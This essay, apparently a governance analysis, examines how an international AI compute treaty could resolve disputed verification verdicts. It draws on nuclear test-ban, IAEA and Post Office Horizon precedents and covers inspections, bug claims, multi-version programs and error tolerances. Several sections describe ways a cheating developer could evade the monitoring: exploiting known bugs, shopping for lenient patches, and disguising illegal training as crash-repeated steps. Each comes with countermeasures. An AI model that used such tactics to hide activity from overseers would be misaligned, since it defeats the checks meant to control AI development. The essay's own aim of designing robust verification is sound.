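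An AI agreement would remove one of these obstacles, because a fail comes from the agreed program and the verifier can demand an inspection without revealing anything about its spies. The demand would also look less like a personal accusation if the agreement made inspection a normal step when milder steps had not explained a fail.

### An inspection article for AI

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* models its inspection article on the one in the Chemical Weapons Convention but changes most of the terms. The trigger is "credible information about dangerous AI activities". A party can ask for an inspection, or the agreement's executive council can propose one after its own analysts report a concern. The article doesn't mention fail verdicts, but an unexplained one would presumably count as credible information.

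Before any inspection, the accused would have 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain itself, half the time that the chemical convention allows. Once the council called for an inspection, the host would have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, other parties could watch the site and search any people and vehicles that leave. The chemical convention exempts people and their private cars from searches. That exemption makes sense for barrels of nerve agent but not for a stolen or incriminating hard drive, which fits in a pocket.

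Each party would face at most 20 inspections a year. The inspectors must take "absolute care" with the host's secrets and pass on only what is relevant to the agreement. The draft cites the rules of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose staff can face criminal penalties for leaks. But unlike the chemical convention, the draft doesn't list what a host may cover or switch off, and a host would want that settled before signing.

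The weakest point is that an inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, whose first members would be the United States and China. If the accused state has a vote, it can block the inspection of its own site. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by excluding the accuser and the accused from the decision, but that would leave nobody to decide on a council of two. Two rival states would need either a neutral third member or a rule that certain findings lead to an inspection without a vote.

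### Three inspections or seven

In the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests. They faced a problem similar to a disputed fail verdict. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion, but they could not always distinguish it from an earthquake. An inspection team could settle a doubtful case by looking for radioactive traces at the site, but the Soviet government regarded foreign inspectors as spies.

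The sides therefore haggled over how many doubtful tremors the inspectors could investigate each year. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy that two or three would be acceptable. Khrushchev believed an American negotiator had already told a Soviet colleague that two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that the negotiator had said eight to ten. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that by early 1963 the Soviets were offering three and the Americans were demanding seven.

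The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered. Suppose the instruments picked up 30 unexplained tremors in a year and five of them were secret tests. Three inspections, chosen at random, would find at least one test 43 per cent of the time, and seven would do so 76 per cent of the time. Good intelligence about where to look would raise both figures. Seismologists could not say whether a 43 per cent risk of being caught would deter the Kremlin, or how much inspectors might learn about Soviet defences on each trip. Daley concludes that three and seven were both political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

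The two sides also disagreed about how inspections should work, so a compromise on five might not have saved the talks. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where inspections were unnecessary. Underground tests continued, and the two sides did not agree to limit them to 150 kilotons until 1974. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that the arms agreements of the early 1970s likewise relied on satellites and other intelligence rather than visits.

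Negotiators of an AI agreement could make the same mistake. The draft treaty gives no reason for its limit of 20 inspections, so one side could easily insist on 30 and the other on ten. They would have a better basis for a number if they first measured how many unexplained fails an honest developer produces in a year, because both sides would then know roughly how many inspections innocent causes could trigger.

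### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea's dispute with the IAEA also began with something like a failed verdict. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors wiped surfaces at the Yongbyon nuclear complex and sent the samples for analysis.

The amount of americium in a plutonium sample shows when the plutonium was separated. Separation removes the americium, and more then builds up as one of the plutonium isotopes slowly decays. The samples pointed to several separations over several years, so North Korea might have had much more plutonium than it had declared.

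The IAEA's samples indicated that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared, but not how much more. The best evidence probably lay in nuclear waste at two undeclared sites, which American satellites had photographed. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded a special inspection, its version of a challenge inspection. North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme, and accused the agency of serving the United States. In March it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in April the IAEA's board referred the matter to the UN Security Council.

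North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, and a 1994 deal with the United States postponed the inspection for years. The deal collapsed before the inspection took place. The samples had shown that North Korea's declaration was false, but because it refused the inspection, outsiders still had to guess how much plutonium it had.

North Korea could not alter the americium in its plutonium, and a prover who has handed over a commitment can't alter its records either, which is encouraging for AI verification. But the North Korean case also shows that an inspection can fail to resolve even a well-founded suspicion if the accused would rather leave the treaty. Because the demand for inspection relied on a rival's satellite pictures, North Korea had an excuse to dismiss it as American spying. A fail from a jointly approved program would be harder to dismiss in that way.

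### Spying, harassment and vanished evidence

A visit to a data centre reveals secrets even if nobody reads a file. The number of chips shows how much a developer can train, and the way they are wired together may be a trade secret. The position of the power lines and cooling plant would interest anyone planning an attack. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the access that reassures a rival also shows it where to strike. Daley adds that AI will make this worse, because better analysis lets inspectors detect more from the same photographs and measurements but also infer more about matters outside the inspection.

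*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes limiting the exposure by inspecting only the largest clusters, and predicts that unique chip identifiers would help. An inspector could then scan labels with a jointly approved reader, without taking photographs. To trace the cables, inspectors would still have to look around the site. The parties could reserve that task for inspectors from neutral countries, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already bars nationals of either side from the inspection team.

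How much a guilty prover could hide before inspectors arrive depends on what it has to move. Servers for this kind of work often hold eight chips each, so 10,000 chips fill about 1,250 servers, and cameras at the gate would show the lorries carrying them away. Deleting records would not help, because missing data already count as a failure. Cables are the main weakness, because even a day's notice, let alone five, is more than enough time to remove one. If the parties to an agreement are worried about a second cable, they need permanent seals and cameras rather than occasional visits.

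A refusal is hard to interpret because the host's excuse may be true. North Korea could have had real military secrets at the two waste sites, as well as undeclared plutonium. The British trials suggest that a host can offer some access to even the most sensitive building. If so, it has little excuse for offering none, and the argument can turn to whether the access it offers would answer the inspectors' question. For example, an AI developer could cover its network equipment and still let inspectors count the servers. How much a flat refusal should count in law depends on who decides the dispute.

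The remaining worry is that a hostile verifier could use repeated inspections to disrupt a competitor's work. Letting states vote to block abusive requests helps only if neutral states hold the votes. Penalties are easier to arrange. The chemical convention's council can consider charging an abusive accuser for the inspection, and the test-ban treaty allows the accuser's right to request another to be suspended. A small bill would hardly trouble a government trying to slow a rival's AI programme, so suspension is probably the better deterrent.

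A quota limits the disruption whatever the accuser's motives, but a prover could wait until the verifier had used up its inspections and then cheat. The verifier would have to keep a few in reserve until the end of the year and avoid using inspections on false alarms. If an agreement ran 3,000 checks a year and one in a hundred failed for innocent reasons, it would produce about 30 false alarms, more than the draft treaty's 20 inspections could cover. If clarification and extra sampling resolved nine in ten of those, only three would need an inspection.

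## The case for examining the program before accusing anyone

If the program has a bug, an inspection will not stop the false alarms. The inspectors will find an ordinary data centre, the verifier will stay uneasy, and the bug will produce another fail on the next similar job. The two sides would do better to look for a fault in the program first.

The program is also the easiest thing to examine. Both sides approved it before the agreement took effect, so both can already read it, and testing it doesn't expose anybody's records. Making an accusation first is riskier, because a government that has publicly called its rival a cheat will find it hard to accept later that the program miscounted.

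If the agreement binds both states, the verifier also has secret training records. It can privately run the disputed program on them and check whether the program fails any training run the verifier knows to be legal. A bug that affects the prover's runs will probably affect some of the verifier's too.

### What "the program was wrong" can mean

A prover that blames the program could be making any of four claims, and each needs different evidence.

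A failed verdict may mean that the code has a bug, meaning that it departs from its specification, the written description of what the program should do. The two sides can look for the bug by reading the code and by running it on made-up records for which they already know the right answer.

The specification may itself differ from the treaty rule, as it might for the model trained in two stages. The program can then follow its specification perfectly and still give an answer that neither government wanted. Tests on the program can't reveal such a mismatch. The evidence would be in the treaty text, the negotiating record, and any answers the two sides gave to hypothetical cases before the dispute began.

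The code that ran may also not have been the agreed code. The usual check is to compare a hash of the program in the enclave with a hash of the approved one. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes two gaps in this check. First, the hash covers the compiled program that the machine runs, so the parties also need to show that it came from the source code they read. The cleanest way is for each side to compile the source itself and get an identical file, but most software is not yet built to allow this. Second, the hash may leave out settings that change what the program does. In the invented case, a settings file with a cap of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would fail an honest run even if all the code was as agreed. Researchers have also broken the protections of commercial enclaves many times, so a chip's signed statement should not settle the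 matter alone.

Finally, the machine may have made an error while running the right code. A random fault is unlikely to happen twice, so the simplest test is to run the check again. One faulty computer in Cankaya's enclave can only block the verdict. But some device has to produce the input signal before it splits to all three computers, and Cankaya leaves open how to feed it in safely. The hashes would reveal a corrupted record, but the instructions and settings need protection too.

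### A crash on day 50

Suppose the prover's run of 6 × 10^25 operations took 70 days and crashed at the end of day 50. After a crash, training software reloads the last saved copy of the model and repeats the steps it had done since. The program is supposed to detect repeated steps and count them once. It does so after most interruptions, which is why nobody has noticed the bug. But this time the restart opened a new log file that began with a copy of all the earlier entries, and the program counted those entries as new work.

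The first 50 days account for about 4.3 × 10^25 operations. Counting them twice brings the total to 1.03 × 10^26, just over the cap of 10^26, and the program returns a fail. If the crash had come on day 40, the total would have been 9.4 × 10^25 and the run would have passed. The same bug can therefore go unnoticed for years.

The prover can find the cause by running the program on its own copy of the records. To convince the verifier, it can write a made-up log with a restart in the same place. Nothing in that log is secret, so the enclave can release the full total and every step of the calculation. The parties would want several such logs, some legal and some not:

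| Made-up log | True total | Correct verdict | Total with the bug | Total with a careless patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, no restart | 6 × 10^25 | Pass | 6 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^25 |
| Legal, restart after day 20 | 6 × 10^25 | Pass | 7.7 × 10^25 | 4.3 × 10^25 |
| Legal, restart after day 50 | 6 × 10^25 | Pass | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Illegal, no restart | 1.2 × 10^26 | Fail | 1.2 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
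| Illegal, restart after day 50 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Fail | 2.1 × 10^26 | 3.4 × 10^25 |

The faulty program gets the verdict right in four of the five cases. The bug appears in the totals before it affects a verdict, since the second log's total is already too high. The test set needs illegal runs, as the last column shows, because a careless patch that ignored everything before the restart would clear the honest prover but also pass a run 20 per cent over the cap.

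The verifier could find the error without the prover's guidance by generating test logs, each with a restart on a random day. A restart in the last third of the run turns a legal total of 6 × 10^25 into a fail, so ten such logs would produce at least one false fail about 98 per cent of the time. The verifier could detect this even if the enclave released only verdicts. Logs without restarts would not reveal the error, even if the verifier tested a million of them.

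Once both sides accept a patch, the enclave runs the corrected program on the original records, which the commitments have locked in. If the run now passes, the bug caused the original failure. If it fails again, the bug was real but something else is also wrong. Without the rerun, a prover could point to any bug in the program and claim it explained the verdict.

A rerun gives the verifier one more answer about secret data, so the parties should first test the patch thoroughly on made-up logs, then run it on the real records only once.

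### Deadlines, and what happens to old verdicts

A prover should have a limited time to blame the program, or it could delay the consequences of a fail indefinitely. It might get two weeks to name the fault and supply a made-up record that triggers it, and the two sides might get another two weeks to test a patch. Two weeks is not much time to find an obscure bug, but unlike most people hunting for bugs, the prover has the exact input that produced the disputed result.

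Some bugs will take longer to find than the deadline allows, so the deadline should limit only how long a bug claim can delay the consequences of a fail. A prover that finds the bug three years later should still get a rerun and, if the rerun passes, have its record cleared.

A patch also casts doubt on earlier verdicts. The restart bug can only make totals too high, so it may have caused false fails but cannot have hidden a violation. A bug that missed some operations could make totals too low and hide violations, so earlier passes would need rechecking. Cankaya already wants old records to stay available for newer software, so the data for rechecking should exist. The parties could rerun a random sample rather than everything. If one in a hundred old passes would now fail, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

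The prover can fairly object to this, because it relied on a pass from a program the verifier had approved and may have spent a great deal of money on the resulting model. But if a patch reopened only the fails, bug claims could never hurt the prover, so it would have an incentive to search for bugs that worked against it and keep quiet about the rest. A reasonable compromise would be to reopen both passes and fails, but to punish a prover for an old pass that becomes a fail only if there is evidence that it knew about the bug and exploited it. The verifier might still ask for limits on what the prover does with the model.

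### Three programs instead of one

Cankaya wants the three computers in the enclave to share as little code as possible, so that they are unlikely to make the same mistake. Safety engineers have long compared the results of separately written programs. The flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two programs and disconnected if their results differed too much. A Swedish railway system turned the signals red if its programs disagreed.

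If the programs fail independently, the chance that all three are wrong at once is tiny. Knight and Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, reports the classic test of that assumption. Students at two American universities, who were told to work alone, wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor, and each had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more random tests and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

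Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two of the tests, eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student had allowed for only one of those angles.

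Knight and Leveson's published counts are detailed enough to work out how three programs picked at random would have done in an enclave like Cankaya's. A single program gave about 700 wrong answers per million tests. With three, about 2,070 tests per million would have ended in disagreement and no verdict, and all three would have been wrong on about one. Full independence would have made that one in six billion. So comparing programs removes nearly all the wrong verdicts, at the price of more checks that end without one, but it is thousands of times less reliable than simple multiplication suggests. (This slightly overstates the danger, since three programs can all be wrong in different ways.)

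The student programs were short, at most about 1,000 lines, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for other software. Supporters of the technique attacked the experiment anyway. Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described the experiment inaccurately.

AI coding tools have since made the experiment easier to repeat. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the original specification to five AI coding systems running 23 models and asked for versions in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200-test screening. Two or more of these 48 failed on the same input 429 times in a million, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. The most common mistake was to draw the circle that passes through three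 points instead of the smallest circle containing them, as specified.

Using rival suppliers did not reliably prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different coding systems in which both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs the two failed on exactly the same inputs. An American and a Chinese team could easily make the same mistake even if each used its own country's AI to write its version. Taking the majority answer of three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

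The restart bug is the sort of mistake that three teams might share. If the specification requires adding up every log entry but doesn't mention that a restart can copy old entries, three competent teams may all write programs that include the copies. All three programs would then return the same false fail.

One remedy is to duplicate the specification as well as the code. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which two independent specifications were checked mathematically for consistency before anyone wrote the programs. The two states could each write a specification from the treaty text and compare them before the first check. Wherever the specifications differed, the negotiators would find a gap in the rule before either side had been accused.

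### What a machine-checked proof can settle

Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. A machine-checked proof shows mathematically that code has a stated property for every permitted input, and a computer can verify each step. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that, in a project with the company Theorem, the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs apply to the compiled code, so nobody has to trust that the compiler translated the source correctly.

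*Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports proofs that the programs will exit normally without crashing or misusing memory. The proofs cover 239 places where test data enters the libraries, and they apply only to inputs under 64 megabytes and to a mathematical model of one type of chip and operating system.

A program with the restart bug could have a proof like that, because it never crashes and only reports the wrong total. The parties would need to prove something else, for example that for any log the total equals the sum of the distinct training steps. This is realistic for a counting program because it is small. Software that judges what a model was used for is much harder to prove correct, since nobody can write down precisely what it should output.

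Even a perfect proof establishes only the property someone chose to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, write in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, choosing the specification and the assumptions becomes the difficult part. Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs. The parties could not use a proof to decide whether a step counts as distinct if the prover deliberately repeats it with slightly different data, or whether last year's training belongs to this year's run.

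A proof that the code follows the specification would still narrow the dispute. If both sides have checked it, the prover can claim an ordinary bug only by showing that the proof's assumptions failed, for instance because the chip behaved differently from the proof's model of it. The remaining dispute would mostly be about what the rule means.

### Go or no-go for nuclear warheads

Nuclear scientists have built instruments, called information barriers, with the same restriction as the enclave. An information barrier takes detailed radiation measurements of an object that may be a warhead and shows inspectors only whether it passed, because the measurements could reveal the design. Cankaya cites two American examples. CIVET ran jointly developed software on simple hardware that both sides could inspect in full. TRIS used custom hardware for a single operation on a compressed version of the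 measurements.

British and Norwegian scientists also developed a prototype in a joint project that began in 2007. In one exercise, Norway played the nuclear-armed state, Britain played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead.

These projects offer more guidance on building the instrument than on handling a "no" result. Cankaya's account of CIVET and TRIS ends with the go/no-go result and gives no procedure for disputing it. No treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to judge a warhead, so governments have not had to work out such a procedure under pressure.

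Inspectors can check an instrument of this kind by pointing it at an unclassified source, whose contents both sides know, before and after a disputed measurement. If it reads the source correctly both times, a general breakdown is unlikely. This check has the same weakness as testing the program on a made-up log. The device can be right about the reference source and still wrong about the warhead, just as the faulty program was right about every log without a restart.

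A radiation test can be simple enough for inspectors to examine every component, but a program that replays AI training jobs and interprets their logs is much larger and will need regular updates as AI software changes. Parties to an AI agreement should therefore expect more bugs than participants in the nuclear projects did, and they have more reason to agree in advance on how to handle them.

### Breath tests and post offices

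Courts have faced the same question when a machine's result could convict someone. In *State v. Chun*, drivers in New Jersey challenged the Alcotest, a breath-testing machine, and asked to see its source code. The manufacturer resisted at first, but experts for both sides eventually examined the code. They found, among other things, a bug that could produce a wrong result when the police took a third breath sample. In 2008, more than two years after agreeing to take the case, the state's Supreme Court held that the machine was reliable enough in general and ordered a correction. In the meantime, it had courts recalculate affected results from the readings on the printout, which is very close to a corrected rerun on the same data.

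The Post Office scandal in Britain shows what can happen when nobody examines the program. The Post Office prosecuted hundreds of branch operators for theft, fraud and false accounting, based on shortfalls reported by its accounting system, Horizon. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise. The defendants could hardly obtain such evidence, because the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu, held the records of known errors. In 2019 the High Court found that bugs had caused false shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

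One of Horizon's bugs closely resembles the invented one. In 2015 a sub-postmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 when her screen froze, and she pressed the key again. The system recorded the transfer four times and left her with an apparent shortfall of £24,000.

The driver could not read the code, and the sub-postmasters could not see the error records. Under an AI agreement the prover can read and run the program, so an innocent prover is in a much better position than a sub-postmaster was. But the verifier cannot see the data, so only the prover can see how the program behaves on its real records. The prover will probably find the bugs that harm it, but it has no reason to report those that help it. The verifier must therefore look for bugs that help the prover, using made-up logs and the verifier's own records.

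The exception is a check that uses secret test questions. In that case the prover is in the same position as the driver, and New Jersey's solution of letting experts examine the secret material might work, as long as the experts don't later help train the prover's models.

The Horizon case also suggests that the parties should keep a shared list of every suspected fault, with each one visible to both sides from the day it is reported. The Post Office told many sub-postmasters that nobody else was having problems. A state accused of cheating should be able to find out at once whether the same program has failed other runs that restarted halfway through.

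### Can a cheat hide behind bugs?

A prover could use bug claims to delay the consequences of a fail. If each claim postponed them by four weeks, and the prover could file one after another, 13 claims would take up a year. A model finished in the meantime could be in service long before anyone ruled on how it was trained. The simplest answer is to make the prover file all its claims within the same two weeks, each with a made-up record that triggers the bug. The two sides can then test them together. A claim without such a record, such as a general complaint that complex software is unreliable, would not postpone the consequences.

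A cheat might also look for a real bug and trigger it deliberately to have an excuse, perhaps by arranging for an illegal run to restart on day 50. The corrected rerun would still catch the violation. If the true total is 1.2 × 10^26, the faulty program counts 2.1 × 10^26 and the patched one counts 1.2 × 10^26, so the run fails both times.

A subtler tactic is for the prover to test patches against its own records until it finds one that brings an illegal run under the cap, then argue for that patch. The verifier can't see the records, so it can't tell that this has happened. Three things make the tactic harder. The patched program must still reject every illegal log in the test set, including new ones the verifier wrote after seeing the patch. The people who approve the patch should judge it against the specification without knowing whether it would change the verdict. The patch will also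 apply to the verifier's runs, so if the prover argues for a lenient way of counting, its rival benefits too.

An honest prover also has little excuse for making a bug claim that fails, because it could have run the patched program on its own records first. Suppose the verifier is 70 per cent sure the prover cheated, and that after a bug claim the corrected rerun still fails for eight in ten guilty provers but only one in ten innocent ones. A second fail would raise the verifier's confidence to about 95 per cent. A guilty prover might therefore do better to make no claim. Its silence would be only weak evidence of guilt, since an innocent prover whose run suffered a hardware fault would have no bug to report either.

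A prover can still argue that the specification misstates the treaty, even after every bug claim has failed, and it may be right. The best protection is for each side to write down its answers to a few dozen awkward cases before the first check, while neither has a verdict to defend. Such cases include a run that restarts or two runs merged into one.

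## The case for writing an error tolerance into the agreement

Some honest runs will fail even after the two sides have fixed every bug they can find. If 1 per cent of checks on a compliant prover fail for innocent reasons, its chance of passing all 3,000 checks in a year is less than one in a trillion. If one check in a thousand fails this way, the chance is only 5 per cent. If the agreement treated every fail as a violation, every signatory would soon be accused of one.

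Governments would excuse some failed verdicts whatever the agreement said, and they would excuse their own more readily. In the summer of 1988 a senior American official told Congress that the Soviet Union had probably broken a limit on the size of nuclear tests. Within weeks an American instrument measured an American test at slightly over the same limit, and the State Department declared the test legal. As with the steps for revealing more evidence, the two sides should agree on a numerical tolerance before either knows whose failed verdicts will need excusing.

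Cankaya already accepts a tolerance in principle, since the stated ideal is that evasion should be either very likely to be caught or too small to matter. Cankaya leaves readers to decide how large evasion must be to matter.

### A margin, a false-alarm rate and an allowance

An agreement can tolerate error in three places:

- A margin applies to the measured quantity. The cap might be 10^26 operations, but the program returns a fail only above 1.05 × 10^26.
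- A false-alarm rate applies to each check. The parties might accept that the program will wrongly fail one compliant run in a hundred.
- An allowance applies to a period. Each party might have up to seven unexplained fails a year before the other may treat them as a violation.

A margin works only for a rule that sets a numerical limit. A ban on unapproved models has no such limit, so the parties can negotiate only the false-alarm rate and the allowance.

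The allowance should be based on the false-alarm rate. If a compliant prover averages 30 false alarms a year, and clarification and extra sampling resolve 27 of them, it will average three unexplained fails a year. An allowance of three would be too tight, because the prover would exceed it by chance about one year in three. It would exceed an allowance of seven about one year in 80. If a cheating prover with the same false-alarm rate added five violations that the program caught and nobody could explain, its total would exceed seven 58 per cent of the time.

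### Where to set the alarm

Suppose the program has to estimate part of the total, perhaps from how busy the chips were. Its readings scatter around the true figure with a standard deviation of 3 per cent of the cap, so about two-thirds fall within that distance of it. If the alarm is set exactly at the cap, a legal run that uses the whole 10^26 will fail half the time.

For a bell-shaped scatter, 5 per cent of readings lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the true value. To hold false alarms to 5 per cent for a run exactly at the cap, the alarm must therefore sit 1.645 × 3, or 4.9 per cent, above it. A run 10 per cent over the cap is then 5.1 points past the alarm, which is 1.7 standard deviations, and the program catches it about 95 per cent of the time. Lower false-alarm rates cost some detection:

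| False alarms for a run exactly at the cap | Alarm, above the cap | Catches a 5% excess | Catches a 10% excess | Catches a 15% excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.9% | 51% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 7.0% | 25% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 9.3% | 8% | 60% | 97% |

A run well below the cap will almost never fail because of noise. In the invented case, the prover declared 6 × 10^25 operations. Noise alone would have to shift the reading by more than 13 standard deviations to push it past 10^26, which will not happen in the lifetime of any agreement. The failure has a larger cause, such as a violation, a bug or a rule that counts last year's training. A margin would not help with that dispute, though an allowance might keep it from becoming a crisis.

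Margins can also hide faults. The restart bug that counted 50 days of training twice produced a total of 1.03 × 10^26. With the alarm at 1.049 × 10^26, the run would have passed, and the bug would have gone undetected until a crash later in some other run.

### How much one fail proves

Suppose one check in 1,000 involves a violation, and the program catches 95 per cent of violations but wrongly fails 1 per cent of compliant checks. (An instrument with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent would achieve these rates for a 10 per cent excess.) In 100,000 checks there are 100 violations, and the program catches 95 of them. It also fails 999 of the 99,900 compliant checks. Of the 1,094 failed checks, only 95, or about 9 per cent, involve violations.

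An official who hears that the test is "95 per cent accurate" may well conclude that a fail is 95 per cent certain to mean cheating. The real figure is much lower because compliant runs vastly outnumber violations, so a test that wrongly fails even a small share of them produces many false alarms.

A second test can help a great deal. If the 1,094 failed runs were retested with a separate method that has the same error rates, about 90 of the 95 violations would fail again, but only about 10 of the 999 compliant runs would. About 90 per cent of the runs that failed both tests would therefore be violations.

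That calculation assumes that the second method makes its mistakes independently. If all the false alarms come from a bug that both methods share, the compliant runs that failed the first check also fail the second, and the probability of a violation stays at about 9 per cent. Even if just one false alarm in ten comes from a shared bug, two fails mean a violation only about 45 per cent of the time. Separately written programs often fail together, so a second fail from such a program deserves much less weight than one from, say, the electricity meters.

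Nobody knows the true rate of violations for a rival state, and how often honest developers would fail still needs measuring.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have worked with agreed error rates for decades. Plutonium in powder or solution sticks to pipes and ends up in waste, so a plant's records seldom match its stocktaking exactly. The IAEA (2022), in its safeguards glossary, calls the gap "material unaccounted for" and calculates it as the opening stock plus everything that came in, minus everything that went out and the closing stock. The gap should be zero for countable items, such as sealed fuel rods, but inspectors expect a nonzero figure at plants that handle loose material, where a zero every time would be odd.

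Inspectors then ask whether measurement error could explain the gap. The glossary lists the error a well-run plant should achieve, from 0.2 per cent for uranium enrichment to 1 per cent for plutonium reprocessing. Inspectors choose the false-alarm probability before running the test and generally keep it small; the usual example is 1 per cent.

A percentage margin that looks harmless for a small quantity may be dangerous for a large one. Suppose a plant handles 1,000 kg of plutonium between stocktakings, with an error of 1 per cent, or 10 kg. If the false-alarm rate is set at 1 per cent, the alarm goes off only when about 23 kg seem to be missing. The IAEA counts 8 kg as enough for a possible bomb, and if somebody took that much, the test would detect it only about 6 per cent of the time. At a plant handling 100 kg, with an error of 1 kg, the test would detect the same loss almost every time.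 A percentage margin on computing power would pose the same problem if the cap were very high.

This is one reason why inspectors also use seals, cameras and their own measurements. They calculate the number of items to measure as *n* = *N*(1 − β^(1/*D*)), where *N* is the total number of items, *D* is how many a diverter would have to falsify, and β is the accepted chance of missing all the false ones. The IAEA commonly aims for a detection probability of 20, 50 or 90 per cent. If ten of 1,000 containers are false, that requires measuring 23, 67 or 206 containers respectively. Even these probabilities assume that measuring a false container always reveals it.

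An unexplained gap is not by itself a violation. Inspectors first treat an inconsistency as a discrepancy and look for an innocent cause, such as a copying error. A large gap in the material balance becomes a "possible anomaly", which may keep the agency from concluding that nothing is wrong. The agency also reports the unaccounted-for amount to the state, usually within 60 days of the end of the month in which it verified the stock. Because every plant of this kind gets a figure, receiving one is not an accusation. Failed verdicts in an AI agreement could become similarly routine if both sides regularly received a count of everyone's failed verdicts.

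The agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

The glossary also describes how a cheat could exploit the tolerance. In "diversion into MUF" (short for "material unaccounted for"), the diverter takes an amount small enough to pass for measurement error. A subtler diverter hides the loss in records that inspectors rarely check, such as those for discarded waste. An AI developer could do much the same by labeling illegal work as training steps repeated after a crash. If the program leaves repeated steps out of the total, the parties should replay a sample of those steps too.

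Unlike missing plutonium, which still exists somewhere and may turn up in a pipe during a later stocktaking, an unrecorded computation leaves no material to find. The parties to an AI agreement therefore cannot count on resolving a discrepancy later.

### The 150-kiloton limit

The closest precedent for a tolerance on a measured cap is the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed in July 1974. It limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, roughly ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine recount in *The Politics of Verification* (1993) that the American arms control agency had recommended a limit of 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the Defense Secretary insisted on at least 150.

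Weapon designers cannot predict a bomb's yield exactly, so the Soviet side raised the idea of an understanding about mistakes. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, the resulting understanding was that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as a violation, but either side could demand consultations about them. The United States added that it would review each breach to make sure it was not part of a general attempt to exceed the limit.

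Nobody defined how large a "slight" breach could be. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Brent Scowcroft, President Ford's national security adviser, directed the American ambassador not to commit to any permissible size. The same memorandum confirmed that the United States would test at design yields right up to 150 kilotons, where small errors were bound to cause trouble.

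The understanding also covered only errors made in building the bombs and did not mention errors made in measuring the explosions from thousands of kilometres away. The two governments had agreed on an allowance, but not on a margin or a false-alarm rate, and they spent the 1980s arguing about measurement.

American seismologists estimated a test's yield from the strength of its shock waves, with a formula based mainly on explosions in Nevada. The hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of these waves than the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan. A Soviet explosion therefore looked bigger than an American one of the same size, unless the formula included a correction. The US government had known about this kind of problem since 1965, when the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska.

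Under the treaty, each side was to reveal the true yields of two tests from each distinct testing area so that the other could calibrate its instruments. But the exchange was to follow ratification, which senators held up partly because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests well enough. The exchange finally took place in June 1988.

In 1976 the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above the 150-kiloton limit. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula for estimating yields needed a correction, but it recommended only about half of what the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. If Soviet rock had exaggerated yields as much as Alaskan rock did, a 150-kiloton test would still have looked like 290 kilotons after the half correction.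 The panel had in effect accepted a high rate of false alarms in order to miss few violations, and the Soviet Union had no say in that choice.

From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, supported the charge. Many seismologists disagreed. According to the University of Alaska Geophysical Institute's *Nuclear Test Detection*, Lynn Sykes and Ines Cifuentes concluded that the seven largest Soviet tests of 1976 to 1982 were all close to 150 kilotons, whereas the accusers' estimates ran from 260 to 800. Evernden and Marsh's *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (1987) likewise blamed the accusations on a failure to allow for geology.

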